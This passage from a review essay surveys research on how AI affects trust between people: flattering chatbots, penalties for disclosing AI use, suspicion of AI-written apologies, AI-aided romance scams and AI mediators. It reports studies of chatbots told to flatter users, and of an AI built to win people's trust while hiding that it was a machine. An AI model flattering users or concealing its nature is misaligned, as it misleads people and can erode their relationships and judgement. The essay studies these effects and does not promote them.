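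Both experiments measured intentions straight after the advice, so they can't show whether the advice stopped anyone from apologising. Some participants in the second experiment may already have made up with the other person. One possible reason for the effect is that the flattering replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to discuss personal problems with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot over three weeks, or to have no such conversations. People with the flattering chatbot became nearly as inclined to seek advice from it as from close friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with their social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral chatbot, but they spent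 no less time with other people.

The difference in satisfaction seems to come partly from how well people felt the chatbot understood them compared with other people. Those with the neutral chatbot felt better understood by other people than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points. With the flattering chatbot, the gap was only 0.13 points, though people in this group did not feel significantly less understood by other people than the neutral group did.

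In a further experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues with 1,099 people, one conversation with a flattering chatbot did not make participants put more blame on the other person in a quarrel or consider that person's perspective less. This is compatible with the earlier results on apologies, since people can feel surer of their own conduct without thinking worse of the other person. It is also some evidence that flattering advice doesn't lower people's opinion of others in general, though neither team reported an effect on generalized trust.

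The researchers instructed GPT-4o, an older model, to flatter or stay neutral, so their results don't show how much current chatbots flatter. But the results suggest that companies have a reason to let chatbots flatter users. When 500 people tried all three styles unlabeled, 55% chose the flattering one as the one they most wanted to continue with, mainly because they felt understood and found it easy to talk to.

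### The cost of admitting to AI use

Using AI can also change how much other people trust the user. *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) describes 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, including students, legal analysts, hiring managers and investors. Participants consistently had less trust in people who disclosed that they had used AI.

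Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, gives three examples of people losing trust in others who disclosed using AI. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that he had used AI for grading, investors trusted firms 18% less when their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Saying that a person had reviewed the AI's work didn't prevent the loss. Trust fell further when somebody else exposed the use of AI.

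In *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann examined why disclosing AI use affects trust. They asked 130 Americans about a human resources manager who says she uses ChatGPT to shortlist job applicants, and 76 had concerns about whether this was socially appropriate. Some thought it was unusual, some thought it was insincere, and others thought she was avoiding her work. In a later experiment with an imaginary case, disclosing AI use made a person seem less typical, which made them seem less committed and less authentic.

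Schilke and Reimann say it is unclear whether the penalty will fade. If people object mainly because using AI is unusual, the penalty should shrink as AI becomes ordinary. But when the two researchers described their experiments in 2025, about half of the people in a global survey of 13,000 had already used AI at work, and the penalty remained even among people who knew AI well.

These experiments measured trust in a particular person or firm soon after a disclosure, not generalized trust or any lasting change. But the penalty could spread to people who don't use AI, because it gives AI users a reason to hide their use. Suppose a client's trust in a designer falls by 20 points if she admits to using AI and by 40 if she hides it and is found out. If the chance of being found out is q, hiding it lowers trust by 40q points on average, so she keeps more trust by staying quiet whenever q is below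 one half.

If 60% of designers use AI and a third of those admit it, then 20% of all designers admit to using AI, 40% use it secretly and 40% don't use it. A client who knows these figures should put the chance that a designer who says nothing about using AI has used it at one half, so a designer who did all the work herself comes under as much suspicion as one who secretly used AI.

Disclosing AI use doesn't always reduce trust. In a study by Akpinar and colleagues, described in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026), readers speculated about who had written a research abstract when it had no statement about AI. A statement settled their suspicions and made the abstract seem more trustworthy, although abstracts written entirely by AI still scored lowest on trust. Lucau and colleagues report that disclosure reduces trust in news but has mixed effects in advertising.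 They note that the studies they reviewed used only American, Dutch and British samples.

These results may differ partly because people start with different assumptions. A client who assumed a human designer did the work may be disappointed to learn that AI was used, while a reader who already suspected it may be relieved to be told plainly. Assumptions can't be the whole explanation, though, because according to *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), disclosure reduced trust in the 13 experiments whether or not participants already suspected that AI was involved.

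### Suspicion, apologies and fakes

Without a disclosure, people are bad at guessing whether AI wrote a text. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) cites six experiments by Jakesch and colleagues in which more than 4,600 participants could not reliably tell whether a person or an AI had written a self-description for a job, a rental or a dating site. Readers are therefore likely to suspect honest writers as often as others.

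Some of this suspicion may depend on human and AI writing appearing side by side. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* describes a "Replicant Effect", in which people trust AI-written text less where they believe human and AI writing are mixed. If a bookshop sells both kinds without reliable labels, its customers have reason to wonder whether each book was written by AI.

*What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026) reports a survey of nearly 1,000 people about working with AI. About 15% complained that colleagues had sent them unreviewed AI output, or described stock phrases and formatting they took as a sign of it. One wrote of such a colleague, "I lose respect/trust in that person." This may be fair to someone who didn't check their work, but it is unfair to a careful writer who happens to use the same phrases.

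Who wrote a message matters especially when the message is an apology. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) reports experiments in which people read fictional messages that apologised or blamed someone. The messages appeared with or without a label saying that AI had helped write them. Readers saw labelled messages as weaker evidence of the sender's moral character.

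That makes sense if AI makes a good apology easy to produce. Suppose a woman thinks an acquaintance is equally likely to be warm or cold. If 60% of warm people but only 20% of cold people would write a graceful apology on their own, receiving one should raise her estimate that he is warm from 50% to 60/(60 + 20), or 75%. If 80% of warm people and 70% of cold people would send one with AI's help, the same apology should raise it only to 80/(80 + 70), or 53%. Someone who sincerely wants to end a quarrel may do better to apologise in person. The experiments measured judgements of one imaginary sender, with no follow-up, so they don't show whether people become more suspicious of apologies in general.

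Suspicion can do more harm when someone in distress asks a stranger for help. *Are you an AI?* (2026) examines crisis counselling in which clients suspected that they were talking to a machine. Counsellors who acknowledged the suspicion and reassured the client had markedly better outcomes than those who avoided the subject. The counsellors chose how to respond, so those who offered reassurance may have been better at their job in other ways. The study concerns trust in one counsellor, but a client who leaves unconvinced may be slower to ask any stranger for help again.

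Fakes can deceive people about who they are dealing with, as well as who wrote the words. In romance-baiting scams, criminals build a relationship online before asking for money, and reported losses in the United States exceed $4 billion. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which people chatted online without knowing that one of their partners was an AI designed to win their trust. They trusted the AI more than the human partner.

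This experiment came closer than the others to measuring generalized trust, because participants answered a question about whether most people can be relied on to keep their promises. But they answered it before they learned about the deception, so their answers can't show whether discovering that a new friend was a machine makes people warier of strangers.

Even before ChatGPT, many Americans believed that fakes affected trust between people. Silver and colleagues cite a 2019 survey in which 54% said made-up news and information had a big impact on people's confidence in each other. The survey is evidence only of what people believe, but that belief might itself lower their trust, even if they rarely see a fake.

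Fakes can do damage even when they are a minority. The bicycle buyer needed to be 80% sure a seller was honest for buying without a refund to be worthwhile. If fake sellers reduced the honest share from 90% to 75%, she would be right to stop buying, even though three-quarters of the sellers she turned away would be honest.

### When AI brings people together

AI can also help people deal with each other. Zhao and colleagues give two examples from politics. Tessler and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, trained an AI mediator to read a group's opinions and write a statement everyone in the group could accept. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators, and their views often moved closer together. Argyle and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, had AI suggest wording to people discussing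 a divisive issue online. The suggestions improved the conversations without changing people's views on policy.

Both studies measured the quality or results of particular discussions, not whether participants thought better of people in general afterwards. Still, people have to talk to each other when an AI mediates. Like the bicycle buyer's refund, the mediator may let them learn about each other, or they may credit it for any agreement they reach.

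For some lonely people, AI may be better than what they have. Zhang and colleagues cite studies in which AI companions reduced loneliness and helped people feel heard. Fang and colleagues cite evidence that chatbots may have helped prevent suicides. In an earlier study described in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), researchers encouraged 89 people to chat socially with AI for at least ten minutes a day, and the participants came to like spending time with other people more.

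These findings are compatible with the student trial, in which a chatbot had no lasting effect on loneliness. A conversation can comfort someone for an evening without making her less lonely two weeks later. The students could also text each other, whereas someone awake at three in the morning may have nobody to contact.

AI may be most useful to people whom others have treated badly. As Silver and colleagues point out, distrust can be a rational response to a life full of hardship, and spending more time with people may be poor advice for someone whose coworkers insult her. Ibrahim and colleagues cite surveys in which many young people found it easier to discuss their mental health with a chatbot than with a doctor or psychologist.

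*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites an experiment on social exclusion in which people who had been ignored on social media were in a better mood after talking to an empathic chatbot than after getting an unemotional acknowledgement. The experiment measured their mood that day, not whether they became more willing to approach people again.

Whether using AI strengthens or weakens people's ties to each other could depend on the advice they get. A woman whose colleagues bully her may tell a chatbot first because it can't repeat what she says around the office. If the chatbot only agrees that her colleagues are terrible, she may feel better and stay away from all of them. She may instead find a colleague who will support her complaint if the chatbot also asks whether anyone at work has been kind to her.
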